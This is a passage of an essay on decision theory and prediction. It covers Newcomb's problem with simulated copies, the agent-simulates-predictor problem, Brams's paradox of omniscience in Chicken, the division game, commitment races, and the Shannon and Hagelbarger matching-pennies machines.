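Ahmed's *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that it is irrational to treat infallibility as making a difference if it means only that the predictor is certainly correct in fact. He attributes the temptation to do so to a well-documented cognitive illusion. The sums above support his argument. Each percentage point of accuracy, including the last, adds $20,000 to the evidential advantage of one-boxing. On the causal score, one-boxing is $1,000 worse at every level of accuracy. So someone who takes both boxes until p reaches 1 and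 then switches isn't following either theory. She could adopt a third rule and ignore any outcome that she is certain won't occur, but then a one-in-a-billion chance of error would reverse her decision.

### Copies and questionnaires

The value of p doesn't affect a causal reasoner's choice, but how the predictor achieves it may. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of her and watches what the copy does. The copy has her memories, believes it is standing in front of two boxes, and is wondering what to do. She is in the same state, so she can't tell whether she is the original or the copy.

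If she is the copy, she chooses before the predictor prepares the box, and her choice causally determines whether the predictor fills it. Cooper and colleagues work through the case where she gives each possibility a probability of one half. Compared with two-boxing, one-boxing gains $1,000,000 (m) if she is the copy and loses $1,000 (k) if she isn't, for an average gain of $499,500. More generally, if c is her probability of being the copy, she should take one box when c·m is greater than (1 − c)k, which with these sums means any c above 1 in 1,001. This reasoning is purely causal and doesn't require her choice to affect the past.

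The argument requires the copy to want the original to have the money. A commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out that inside a simulation the predictor could fill the simulated box at any time. Aaronson replied that even a simulated chooser aims, by assumption, to maximise what the "you" in the real world earns. If the copy wanted only the money in the boxes she could see, she would have the same reason as anyone else to take both.

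Now suppose the predictor uses a personality test that she took last year. She has no reason to wonder whether she is the test, as she might with a simulation. The contents of the box depend on answers she has already given, so a causal reasoner takes both boxes. If the test is as accurate as the simulation, an evidential reasoner who knows nothing about her own results treats the two predictors alike. If she can already tell how the test classified her, though, her choice may give her no further evidence about the box, and then she too should take both. For an updateless agent, it isn't clear how far the test result counts as depending on her decision procedure. Soares and Fallenstein say that a satisfactory version of the theory would have to explain how a choice bears on other people's imperfect models of the chooser, and they think this is hard to do in general.

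Aaronson argues that no reliable predictor could manage with less than a copy of the chooser. He imagines a chooser whose mind wanders to a summer camp. She counts the letters in the words that came to her, gets 27, and takes one box because the number is odd. To predict this, the predictor must reproduce her memories and everything else that could affect her choice. He calls the task "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it could also predict anything else about you.

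Commenters objected that the predictor has to forecast only which box the chooser picks, and might need only a small part of her brain for that. Aaronson answered that she could base the decision on any memory or feeling she liked. But most people would take whichever option some argument had persuaded them to take, and a predictor could find out which argument by asking. One commenter made this point against Aaronson's own solution, arguing that if it became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether a person knew and accepted it.

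Cooper and colleagues mention a way to extend the argument to predictors that don't run copies. Perhaps the chooser should identify with anything sure to act as she does, whatever it is made of. This is easier to accept for a detailed model of her reasoning than for a test score.

In one model of a fallible predictor, the predictor tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the chooser and acts on the result, and on heads it decides at random whether to fill the box, so it is right 75 per cent of the time. The probability that the chooser is the simulated copy depends on how to divide belief among copies when their number varies, which is disputed. It is a quarter on one view and a third on the other. A causal reasoner would take one box on either view, since the expected gain over taking both is $249,250 at a quarter and about $332,667 at a third.

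They also prove that, under fairly general conditions, a causal reasoner who takes account of possibly being a copy can settle on the policy she would have wanted to commit to beforehand, though it may not be the only policy she can settle on. If the forecast can jump when the chooser's odds change by a tiny amount, then in some problems no reasonable way of assigning beliefs about being a copy leads a causal reasoner to the best policy. The predictor that fills the box when one-boxing is more likely than not has a jump of this kind at one half, but the theorem doesn't show that every such jump keeps a causal reasoner from the best policy.

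An experimenter can put a person in something like this position without a brain scanner. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, Schwarz argues that believing your choice has been predicted is enough to face the problem. He sketches a version with $10 in the transparent box, either $1,000 or nothing in the opaque one, and a pill that stops the chooser forming memories for a few minutes. With the pill, an experimenter could offer the boxes twice and use the first choice to predict the second. The chooser wouldn't know which offer she was facing, and the first offer would serve as the simulation.

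### When the chooser can compute the forecast

So far the chooser hasn't been able to work out the forecast. Gary Drescher, who wrote about Newcomb's problem in *Good and Real*, raised a case where she can, now known as "agent simulates predictor". The predictor has the chooser's program but too little computing power to run it, so it reasons about the program in general terms. The chooser has enough computing power to run the predictor and see what it forecast.

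That power would help Scriven's contrary chooser, but this one only wants money, and it seems to cost her $999,000.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an updateless agent that decides by searching for proofs. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best, it looks for a proof that one of its policies would lead to that outcome, and it adopts the first policy for which it finds one. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, it can prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, because the same program produces both the predictor's forecast and the agent's choice.

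Against the weak predictor, the search goes wrong:

1. The agent has time to run the predictor, so it can prove what the forecast is.
2. If the forecast is "one box", it can prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. That is the best outcome on its list, so it takes both.
3. If the forecast is "both", it can prove that taking both leads to $1,000 and taking one leads to nothing, so again it takes both.
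4. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can follow the previous three steps, which are short. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves the opaque one empty.

The agent gets $1,000 and the forecast is correct. An agent with too little computing power to run the predictor would have relied on its general accuracy, and could have taken one box and collected the million.

The events are consistent, even though the agent treats the forecast as fixed while the predictor bases it on what the agent will do. The predictor reasons correctly about the agent, and the agent computes the forecast correctly. But the agent evaluates one-boxing incorrectly. Once it has worked out the forecast, it treats it like any other known fact about the world and no longer as something that depends on its own program.

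### More computing power against stronger axioms

Vladimir Slepnev, who published a statement of the problem in 2011, also devised a formal model in which each side can predict the other, one because it has more computing power and the other because it has stronger axioms. The side with more computing power uses the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the whole numbers. The other side uses those of ZFC, the standard theory of sets, which can prove that PA never proves anything false. PA can't prove this about ZFC, or even about itself.

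| Chooser searches | Predictor searches | Chooser takes | Chooser gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | PA proofs of any length | One box | $1,000,000 |
| PA proofs of any length | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first arrangement, the predictor fills the box if it finds a proof that the chooser takes only one. The chooser can't carry out the predictor's enormous search, but she can reason about it. She knows that PA proves only truths, so if the predictor proves she will take one box, she will. Her own program stops after a limited number of steps, and PA can check any finite run of a program line by line, so if she takes one box, the predictor will find a proof of it. She therefore has a short proof that she takes one box exactly when the predictor predicts it, so one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. As long as ZFC is consistent, she won't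 find a proof that any choice leads to $1,001,000, so she takes one box.

In the second arrangement, the chooser can work through the predictor's limited search to find out what it forecast. She then goes through the steps above and takes both boxes. The predictor quickly proves that she will take both.

Perhaps she is right to take both boxes, since her axioms don't allow her to prove that the predictor's are even consistent, and so she has no guarantee that its forecast tracks what she does. But the proofs she finds are still odd. She isn't going to take one box, so any statement of the form "if I take one box, I get such-and-such" has a false first half and is therefore true in the logician's sense. She proves that if she takes one box she gets nothing, doesn't prove that if she takes one box she gets a million, and then decides as though the first statement described what one-boxing would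 bring.

Soares and Fallenstein show that proofs of this kind can mislead in much simpler settings. Their example is a program that always outputs "low", in an environment that pays 3 for "high", 2 for "medium" and 1 for "low". One can prove that the program never outputs "medium", and so can also prove that if it did, it would get 3. Someone who uses the proof-searching method to find the program's best option may therefore pick "medium". In their view, nobody yet had a satisfactory account of what would happen if a fixed procedure gave a different output.

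In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz similarly objects that proponents of a close relative of UDT ask the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood without explaining how to work out what follows from it. He suggests that she could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain option. This supposition isn't impossible, since such agents exist. In Drescher's case, it would favour one-boxing, because the weak predictor fills the box for agents who visibly one-box. But this holds only if she sets aside the forecast she has already computed.

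### Deciding before thinking for long

If she loses the money because she knows the forecast, she might do better to decide before she knows it. Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, a post indexed under *Agent Simulates Predictor* on the discussion forum LessWrong, takes this approach. The agent thinks for a short time, picks a policy using the beliefs it has by then, and keeps to it whatever it learns later. When it picks, it knows that the predictor is good at forecasting agents like itself, but it hasn't yet run the predictor. One-boxing looks better at that stage, so the agent chooses it. The predictor can follow a decision that took so few steps, so it fills the box.

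The agent may compute the forecast and discover that the million is there. It must then leave the $1,000 behind, even though it knows for certain that it could take it. If an agent would take the $1,000 at this point, the predictor expects it to take both boxes.

That $1,000 is a small loss. The more serious problem is that the agent makes its most important decision when it knows least. If its early impression of the situation is wrong, and the predictor in fact fills the box by tossing a coin, the agent gains nothing by having committed to one-boxing. Adding exceptions to the policy would help only if the agent could distinguish a forecast that really is independent of its choice from one that merely looks fixed after enough computation, which the proof-searching agent couldn't do. If its policy had allowed it to take both boxes on finding that the forecast didn't depend on its choice,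 it would have done so, because it concluded exactly that as soon as it had computed the forecast.

The agent also has to stop deliberating at the right moment. Suppose, in an invented example, that the agent needs 800 steps to understand the problem and the predictor can follow up to 5,000 steps of its reasoning. The agent can then commit at any point between the two. If the predictor can follow only 500 steps, the agent must either commit before it understands the problem or commit too late for the predictor to see. An agent that doesn't know which predictor it will meet can't choose a stopping point that works for all of them.

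Some people doubt that the problem is a fair test. Chris Leong raises the question in the title of a post listed in the same LessWrong index. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box depend only on what the chooser will do, but here they can also depend on how she decides. If two choosers both take one box, the predictor may fill it only for the one whose reasoning was short enough to follow. A problem could similarly pay people for considering their options in alphabetical order, but losing money in it would not be a fault in a decision theory.

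The comparison is a bit unfair to Drescher's case. The predictor there cares about the agent's reasoning only as evidence of what she will do, and a short argument is the only evidence it can read. People are often in this position with each other, as when a lender must decide whether to trust a borrower cleverer than he is. It seems reasonable to expect a good way of choosing to cope with that, at least when the other party can follow a simple commitment. When the other party can't follow even that, the agent's loss reflects the predictor's limits more than a fault in how she chooses.

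Soares and Fallenstein think it is unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent at all. Their example is a game in which two players divide $10, and the player who can simulate the other gets less.

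## Chicken and the division game, where the better predictor gets less

In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. From best to worst, the outcomes for each driver are going straight while the other swerves, both swerving, swerving alone, and crashing. The table ranks these outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the chooser's rank first in each cell.

| | Predictor swerves | Predictor goes straight |
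|---|---|---|
| Chooser swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Chooser goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), the political scientist Steven Brams considers what happens if one driver is omniscient and the other knows he is. If she swerves, he will foresee it and go straight, and she gets 2. If she goes straight, he will foresee that too and swerve, because he prefers 2 to 1. So she goes straight and gets her best outcome, while he gets his second worst. Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience.

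### What the chooser has to know

The predictor does worse only because she knows about his ability. Suppose for now that the ranks are payoffs. In the mixed equilibrium, where neither driver can predict the other, each swerves half the time and averages 2.5 (the author's own arithmetic, like every unattributed sum below). If he secretly becomes omniscient and she keeps playing the same way, he goes straight whenever she is about to swerve and swerves whenever she isn't. They never crash, and both average 3. If she finds out, she goes straight every time, so he always swerves, and his average drops to 2 while hers rises to 4.

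He doesn't have to know that she knows. Whatever he thinks her reasons are, he foresees that she won't swerve, so he prefers to get out of the way.

Besides the mixed equilibrium, Chicken has two equilibria in fixed actions, with a different driver swerving in each. If the predictor would have swerved anyway, he loses nothing by predicting, but if the chooser would have swerved, his payoff falls from 4 to 2. The chooser can't lose by being predicted here, because she gets her best outcome, 4. But she can guarantee herself only 2, by swerving. Getting 4 depends on the predictor preferring humiliation to a crash.

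It also depends on his accuracy. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, work out a chooser's average payoff against a predictor who is right with probability p and always acts on his forecast. Applied to Chicken, their method gives

$$V(\text{straight}) = 4p + 1(1-p), \qquad V(\text{swerve}) = 2p + 3(1-p)$$

so going straight is better when p is above one half. But the ranks hide how bad a crash is. If a crash is worth −95 and the other payoffs stay the same, she should go straight only if p is above 0.98. A driver who values her life can exploit an omniscient predictor, but probably not one who is merely very good.

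### Six games out of 78

There are 78 different games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties, counting games as the same if they differ only in how the players or actions are labelled. Brams finds the paradox in six of them, Chicken and five others. In all six, when the chooser knows the predictor is omniscient, she gets her best outcome and he doesn't get his. Neither player has a dominant action, meaning one that is best whatever the other does, that would lead to this result without the omniscience.

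Brams and Kilgour add that all six games have two equilibria in fixed actions, one that the chooser likes best and one that the predictor likes best. Normally it is unclear which one they will end up in, but if the predictor will respond optimally to whatever the chooser does, she can choose the equilibrium she prefers.

Some of these games are less unpleasant than Chicken. Suppose two friends want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a concert and the other a film. If one can predict where the other will go, and the other knows this, the other will choose their own favourite and the predictor will follow. The predictor gets his second-best outcome, and he may be glad that they didn't miss each other.

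Brams mentions two more games in which the chooser can hold the predictor to her second-best outcome, which ranks even lower for him. Both players would prefer another outcome, but they can't reach it if he is omniscient and she knows he is. Here is a game that fits this description, again with the chooser's rank first.

| | Predictor takes X | Predictor takes Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes A | 4, 3 | 2, 4 |
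| Chooser takes B | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Without foresight, she takes A, which is better for her whatever he does, and he responds with Y and gets 4. If she knows he can foresee her action, she takes B, because he will then take X and she will get 3 instead of 2. His payoff falls from 4 to 2. This game has only one equilibrium, so his loss doesn't depend on which equilibrium we compare it with. They would both be better off with A and X than with B and X, but he can't get her to take A, because she knows he would respond with Y.

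### The division game

The division game, which Soares and Fallenstein credit to Vladimir Slepnev, has the same problem. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. One player is a human, and the other is an agent that follows updateless decision theory and can simulate her completely.

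In Soares and Fallenstein's telling, the human doesn't really know how the agent works, but she has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, it will foresee this and write 1, since a dollar is better than nothing. So she writes 9, and the agent writes 1. (She shouldn't write 10, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote, and would have no reason to leave room for her.)

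Soares and Fallenstein suggest that her inability to predict the agent gives her a kind of "epistemic high ground". A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post about this game, objects that she does correctly predict the agent. This seems right, since she can't simulate the agent but can work out from its incentives how it will respond to a 9, which is all she needs.

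If the players could write only 1 or 9, the game would be almost the same as Chicken, with writing 9 equivalent to going straight. The one difference is that a player who writes 1 gets a dollar whatever the other does, whereas a driver who swerves does better if the other swerves too. With all eleven numbers available, any two numbers that add up to 10 form an equilibrium, so again there is no single payoff the agent would have got without its foresight. Five each is the obvious benchmark. The human can guarantee only zero, because the agent could always write 10.

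Now suppose the agent is a bounded predictor. The human writes either 5 or 9, and the agent predicts the number with accuracy p. The agent always best-responds to its prediction, so it writes 5 if it expects 5 and 1 if it expects 9.

If she writes 5, she gets $5 whether or not the forecast is right, because the numbers add up to 10 or to 6. If she writes 9, she gets $9 when the forecast is right and nothing when it is wrong, since 9 and 5 add up to 14. So writing 9 is better when

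$$9p > 5, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 0.556$$

| Accuracy p | Human writes | Human's average | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | $5.00 | $3.00 |
| 0.55 | 5 | $5.00 | $3.20 |
| 0.60 | 9 | $5.40 | $0.60 |
| 0.90 | 9 | $8.10 | $0.90 |
| 1.00 | 9 | $9.00 | $1.00 |

The agent benefits from better forecasts until they are accurate enough for her to rely on, and then it loses most of its income. Further improvement helps it only a little. The table assumes that the agent trusts each forecast completely. An agent that understood her reasoning would know that she would write 9 and would ignore an occasional forecast of 5, but this would only make writing 9 safer for her.

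### Refusing an unfair split

An obvious reply is that the agent shouldn't accept $1. It could adopt a policy of writing 5 whenever it foresees a number above 5. A human who knew about this policy would write 5, because writing 9 would get her nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case where an agent does better by refusing to pay. A researcher who has a wealthy trading program's source code, and can predict it perfectly, has built a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million if released. Once he releases it, the program can stop it only by paying him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the program will pay. A program that decides what to do after the release will pay, because $100 million is less than $150 million, so he releases the virus. An updateless agent refuses, because a program with a policy of refusing never faces the threat.

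The same kind of agent accepts $1 from the human because it treats her choice as fixed. The researcher has read the program's code, so the program's policy affects what he does. The human hasn't read any code and relies on the agent's reputation. Once the agent has simulated her and found that she writes 9, refusing would only cost it a dollar. A policy of refusing therefore helps if people know that agents of this kind refuse, but if they don't know, they write 9 and everyone gets nothing.

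The agent can reduce this risk by refusing only some of the time. The human does better by writing 9 than by writing 5 only if the chance that the agent will give way is above 5/9, and it doesn't matter to her whether the agent might refuse by mistake or by policy. Suppose the agent tosses a coin whenever it foresees a 9, and writes 1 on heads and 5 on tails. Writing 9 then earns her $4.50 on average, so she prefers to write 5. If she hasn't heard about the policy and writes 9 anyway, the agent still gets $1 half the time.

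It is less clear what the agent should count as unfair. One commenter on the *Prisoner's Dilemma* post asks why the agent doesn't modify itself to write 9 every time. If the human knew that it had, she would write 1. The players' positions in this game are so similar that an even split is hard to dispute, but in most bargains the positions are less alike, and each side can sincerely believe it deserves 6.

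### Declining to look

The agent could also choose not to simulate her. If it writes 5 without simulating her and she has written 9, she gets nothing. But this deters her only if she believes the agent won't simulate her. If she thinks the chance that it will is above 5/9, she should still write 9.

She has good reason to think so, because looking in secret can't hurt the agent. If she wrote 5, it writes 5 as it would have anyway, and if she wrote 9, it gains a dollar by writing 1. A promise not to look is therefore hard to believe. The agent would do better to make looking useless, for example by handing in its number in front of her before she chooses hers. But then it is committing first, and it might as well hand in a 9.

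Because the better predictor gets less in Chicken, it might prefer not to play. A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that God, if he exists, doesn't play the game.

### Commitment without a promise

The human's advantage may have little to do with prediction. As another commenter points out, she would get the same result by showing the agent her 9 and leaving the room before it wrote anything. The economist Thomas Schelling made commitments of this kind central to the study of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980). He argued that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up some of her own options. The other side has a reason to hold out if it hopes she will concede, and it loses that reason once she can't. Brams and Kilgour mention a driver in Chicken who rips off the steering wheel in full view of the other driver.

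Some commenters objected that the human has only made a move and hasn't committed to anything. She hasn't committed in the ordinary sense, because she can still change her mind. But she gets the effect of a commitment without having to bind herself, as Nora did when she knew that Sam could foresee her. The driver, by contrast, has to destroy her steering wheel and hope that the other driver notices. The human can't bluff, though, so she does have to follow through.

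A commenter adds that a rock on the accelerator would beat any intelligent driver at Chicken. Others reply that a rock can't win anything, because it has no preferences. But a driver who has panicked or passed out does have preferences, and the other driver still has to swerve. Being unable to respond to the other side, or having no need to, helps in each of these cases. An agent that has already simulated its opponent is in the opposite position, because it knows exactly what it has to respond to.

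### Punishment and second moves

A human who expects the agent to punish her for writing 9 won't write it. As one commenter notes, this changes the game, because $1 isn't the agent's real payoff if it dislikes being exploited so much that it would rather have nothing. The paradox applies only when the predictor would rather give in than fight and the chooser knows this.

Brams and Kilgour's account of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis shows how much this matters. The Soviet Union could withdraw its missiles or keep them in Cuba, and the United States could blockade the island or bomb the missiles. Many analysts have treated the crisis as Chicken. If it was, the United States preferred a Soviet victory to a war, so Soviet leaders who expected the Americans to predict their choice should have kept the missiles. But Brams and Kilgour think the United States would have preferred to attack if the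 missiles stayed. They quote Robert Kennedy: "If they did not remove those bases, we would remove them." With these preferences, the Soviet Union gets its worst outcome if it keeps the missiles and the United States foresees it. If it withdraws them, both sides get their second-best outcome, which is roughly what happened.

They find eight games in which a good enough predictor brings about an outcome that is at least second best for both sides, even though it isn't an equilibrium. In one of them, which they apply to Iran and Israel in 2015, the predictor must be right more than three quarters of the time if we treat the ranks as payoffs. One can doubt the history, since they chose the rankings for crises whose outcomes they already knew. But whether or not the history is right, foresight helps a predictor who would carry out the threat, whereas in Chicken it hurts one who would back down.

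If the players will meet again, even an agent that cares only about money can gain by punishing. Refusing a 9 costs the agent $1 today, but if the refusal persuades the human to write 5 next time, the agent gets $4 more than it would from another 9. *Superior Beings* (Brams, 2007) discusses threats and repeated play in a chapter on immortality.

Brams's own solution to the paradox is to let the players move more than once. Their first choices only determine where the game starts, and they can then take turns to change their actions. Suppose both drivers start by swerving, and the chooser is thinking of switching to going straight:

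1. If she switches, the outcome becomes 4 for her and 2 for the predictor.
2. He would then switch to going straight too, and both would be at 1.
3. She would back down, because swerving alone gives her 2.
4. He would stop there, because he has his 4.

If she looks ahead, she sees that she would exchange a 3 for a 2, so she doesn't switch. The same reasoning applies to him, so both keep swerving.

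Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that the paradox has no resolution in what he calls normal games. If these are games in which each player chooses once, he seems to be right, because Brams changed the rules and didn't show how an omniscient player could do better under the original ones. The new rules don't suit drivers, who can't back down after a crash. They make more sense for strikes or trade disputes, where both sides can suffer for a while and then give way. Brams describes a second paradox, also found in six games, in which further moves may not help.

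Jordan thinks omniscience can also help a player. For example, it protects against what he calls the paradox of altruism, in which everyone tries to get the best outcome for the others and they all end up worse off. But he argues that other divine properties can be strategic liabilities too. Brams found that in 31 of the 57 games where the players disagree about the best outcome, a superior being gains nothing from any of three further powers (moving, staying put and making threats).

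### Commitment races

If whoever commits first gets $9, both players will want to be first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that this can end in disaster when they commit too soon. He is writing about "consequentialists", agents that choose entirely on the basis of expected consequences. They don't care about history, even if someone's past malice is the reason they now face bad options. If a consequentialist finds that the other side has already committed to 9, it writes 1, which gives the other side a reason to make that commitment.

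In a simple model of how the race could go, each player in the division game either commits to 9 at once or waits to see what the other has done. If both wait, they split the money evenly.

| | Other waits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Player waits | $5, $5 | $1, $9 |
| Player commits | $9, $1 | $0, $0 |

This game has the same structure as Chicken, with committing equivalent to going straight. In the mixed equilibrium, each player commits with probability 0.8, so 64 per cent of the time they both commit and get nothing. Each player averages $1.80, but would get $5 if both waited.

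The players also have a reason to commit before they have thought much. A consequentialist that thinks for longer may discover that the other side has already committed, and give in. It would have done better not to find out, as long as the other side knew it hadn't. *The Commitment Races problem* notes that the pressure to commit early is greatest when others can observe your thoughts and act on them, because then you can't bluff. But a player who commits early doesn't know whether the other would have offered an even split or has already committed to 9 as well. An updateless agent that picks its policy early has the same problem.

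This assumes that players can bind themselves and that others can tell, which is usually not true of people. Kokotajlo recalls a board game in which a friend said he was committed to making Kokotajlo lose if he made a certain move. Kokotajlo didn't comply. He worries about artificial agents that can modify themselves, for which binding commitments might be easier.

He also defines consequentialists narrowly, and players are much less tempted to commit against an agent that refuses to reward threats. A mandatory delay might also help if it let each side withdraw its commitment after seeing the other's, but the players could then start racing over who withdraws.

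The order of commitments can matter even more with three players. In an example from *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023), one player forces a second to comply by threatening to pass the game to a third, whose best move would leave the second worse off. If the third player commits first, it can cancel the threat.

### When both sides can predict

If each driver in Chicken can foresee what the other will do, they can both be right, because neither is trying to defy the other's forecast. But when each gives the best response to a correct forecast, one swerves and the other doesn't, and their foresight doesn't determine which one swerves.

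If the two sides predict each other by simulation, they face the same regress as Scriven's chooser and her predictor. The side with more computing power sees what the other does when it gives up simulating. If the other side goes straight, the more powerful side has to swerve. Its extra computing power has made it the one that responds, unless it settled on a policy beforehand and the other side knows that policy.

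The drivers do better if each believes that the other will reason exactly as they do. Douglas Hofstadter called such players "superrational". They compare only the outcomes in which both do the same thing. In Chicken, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 1 if both go straight, so both swerve, as *Superrational types* (2018) explains. In the division game, two superrational players would both write 5. Hofstadter's method works only for symmetric games, but *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extends the idea to asymmetric games between players who can read each other's minds. The human in the division game shouldn't reason like this, though, because she expects the agent to respond to her number rather than copy it.

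Players who can read each other's policies could also make conditional commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) discusses these for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An unconditional promise to cooperate doesn't help, because the other player would still defect. Cooperation can be stable if each player commits to cooperating only when the other does.

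In the division game, each player could similarly commit to writing 5 if the other has the same rule, and 9 otherwise. A player facing this rule would do best to adopt it too. But the players still have to agree on the terms. If one commits to accepting only an even split, and the other to accepting only a six-four split in its own favour, neither gets anything, even though each can predict the other perfectly.

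## Matching pennies, where being predicted costs the chooser

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal their coins together. One player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the predictor wants a match and the stake is 1. He takes 1 from the chooser each time he guesses her side correctly and pays her 1 each time he doesn't.

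In Chicken, the chooser could exploit the predictor because he preferred giving way to crashing. Here she has nothing to threaten him with, because whatever she loses, he gains. If his forecast is right with probability p and he always acts on it, her average payoff per round is

$$V = (1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$$

| Accuracy p | Chooser's average | Predictor's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
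| 1 | −1 | 1 |

The author calculated these figures and every unattributed one below. In Chicken and the division game, better forecasts started to help the chooser above some threshold, but matching pennies has no such threshold. Every percentage point of accuracy above one half moves 0.02 per round from the chooser to the predictor, so he defeats her in all three senses. A predictor who was usually wrong would lose money to her, but only until he noticed and began reversing his guesses.

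### What a fair coin protects against

Suppose the chooser plays heads with probability q, and the predictor knows q but can't foresee which side will come up. His best guess is the more likely side, so her average payoff per round is −|2q − 1|. If she plays heads 60 per cent of the time, she loses 0.20 a round. If she tosses a fair coin, she breaks even, because he can't expect to guess right more than half the time, even if he is far cleverer than she is and knows she is tossing a coin.

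An omniscient predictor foresees the toss itself, so p is 1 whatever q is. She loses every round, just as she would if she always played heads. In symbols, with σ for her odds, x for the side she ends up playing and a for his guess:

$$\max_{\sigma}\ \min_{a}\ u(\sigma,a) = 0 \qquad\qquad \max_{\sigma}\ \sum_x \sigma(x)\,\min_{a}\ u(x,a) = -1$$

On the left, he has to choose one response to her odds, while on the right he can choose a separate response to each result of the toss.

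Matching pennies separates omniscient and bounded predictors more sharply than any of the earlier cases. Nora could guarantee herself the same payoff against either kind, and in the usual form of Newcomb's problem, foreseeing a coin toss didn't change the chooser's average payoff. In matching pennies, a chooser who tosses a coin breaks even if the predictor can't foresee the toss and loses every time if he can. More computing power helps him only if it lets him foresee the toss, and a perfect simulator can foresee it only if she tossed the coin before he copied her.

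In intermediate cases, he sees the coin in a fraction s of the rounds and guesses in the others. His accuracy is then (1 + s)/2 and her average payoff is −s, so if he sees the coin one time in ten, she loses an average of 0.10 a round.

The fair coin also stops her from winning on average. If her opponent plays heads nine times in ten, she averages 0 by tossing a coin and 0.80 by playing tails every time. Each player is therefore tempted to stop using the coin and look for patterns in the other's play, but responding to those patterns is likely to create a pattern in their own.

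### Guessing machines

Most people who try to randomise in their heads unintentionally leave patterns. In the 1950s, two engineers at Bell Laboratories, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, built relay machines to exploit these patterns. Hagelbarger (1956), in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, presented his as a step towards computers that adjust to a changing environment, which he thought might be valuable to a telephone company with many customers. Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a simpler version in a 1953 memo. The memo, as quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, contrasts the mathematician John von Neumann's game-theoretic approach with that of a character in an Edgar Allan Poe story who reads his opponents. Shannon thought his machine's approach was closer to that of Poe's character.

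Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, set out the rules of both machines. Shannon's machine distinguishes eight situations, according to whether the opponent won or lost the play before last, whether she then repeated her side or switched, and whether she won or lost the last play. For each situation, it stores whether she repeated or switched next on the last two occasions. If she did the same thing both times, the machine predicts that she will do it again. Otherwise it plays at random. For example, if she has twice won, repeated her side, won again and then switched, the machine predicts a switch the third time.

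Hagelbarger's machine uses the same eight situations, but defines them by its own plays and results instead of its opponent's. For each situation, a counter running from −3 to +3 records whether repeating or switching would have won more often. The machine follows the counter if it won the last two times in that situation, follows it with probability 3/4 if it won one of them, and plays at random if it lost both.

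The engineers connected the two machines through a third that acted as umpire and let them play several thousand games. Shannon's machine used about half as many relays as Hagelbarger's and won by about 55 to 45. When Breazu and colleagues programmed both machines and ran ten matches, Hagelbarger's was ahead in three of them after 50 plays, but after 100 plays Shannon's led in all ten, by 55.8 to 44.2 on average. They also wrote a program that searches the whole history of play for the longest recurring sequence that gives a clear prediction. It averaged 57.3 out of 100 against Shannon's machine. At that rate, the loser loses about 0.15 a round.

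These scores come from machines playing each other, so they are weak evidence of how predictable people are. Breazu and colleagues also tried their program on people, and it usually won. They don't give the scores because the results varied a lot from person to person and they hadn't played enough games. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), which links to a version anyone can play, calls it very difficult to beat.

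A player who knows the rule of Shannon's machine can beat it three times in four. When her last two responses in a situation were the same, the machine bets that she will respond that way again, so she does the opposite and wins for certain. Her last two responses now differ, so the machine plays at random the next time that situation arises. She wins half of those rounds, and by repeating her latest response she sets up another certain win. Her average payoff is 0.50 a round. Like Scriven's contrary chooser, she works out the forecast and defies it. She has to remember her last two responses in each of eight situations, which is probably too much for most people playing at normal speed but would be easy for another machine.

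### Later programs, and people who know they face one

Later programmers have mostly kept the game and changed the method of prediction. Satat, in *Mind Reader*, describes a program that guesses whether the user will press the left or the right key. Satat's starting point is that people find it extremely hard to make each press independent of the ones before. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) uses the idea that players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. One player might follow a habit, another might respond to that habit, and a third might respond to the response. The program revises its model of the person as the game goes on.

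People can become harder to predict when they know they are being predicted. *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity* reports experiments in which people played attackers against several kinds of automated defender. A random guess about an attacker's next move would be right 25 per cent of the time. The paper counts a person as predictable if the model was right about more than 40 per cent of their decisions, and as unpredictable if it was right about 15 to 35 per cent. Modelling the attackers gave the defender much less of an advantage once they realised it was predicting them. Some stayed predictable, some played more or less at random, and others began to anticipate the defender's predictions and do the opposite.

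So a hit rate measured on people who don't know about the predictor may not last once they find out. The problem also affects much larger statistical models of human choice. It matters less for poker programs that aim to be hard to exploit, because they can win without forecasting a particular opponent.

### Racing a computer that reads brain signals

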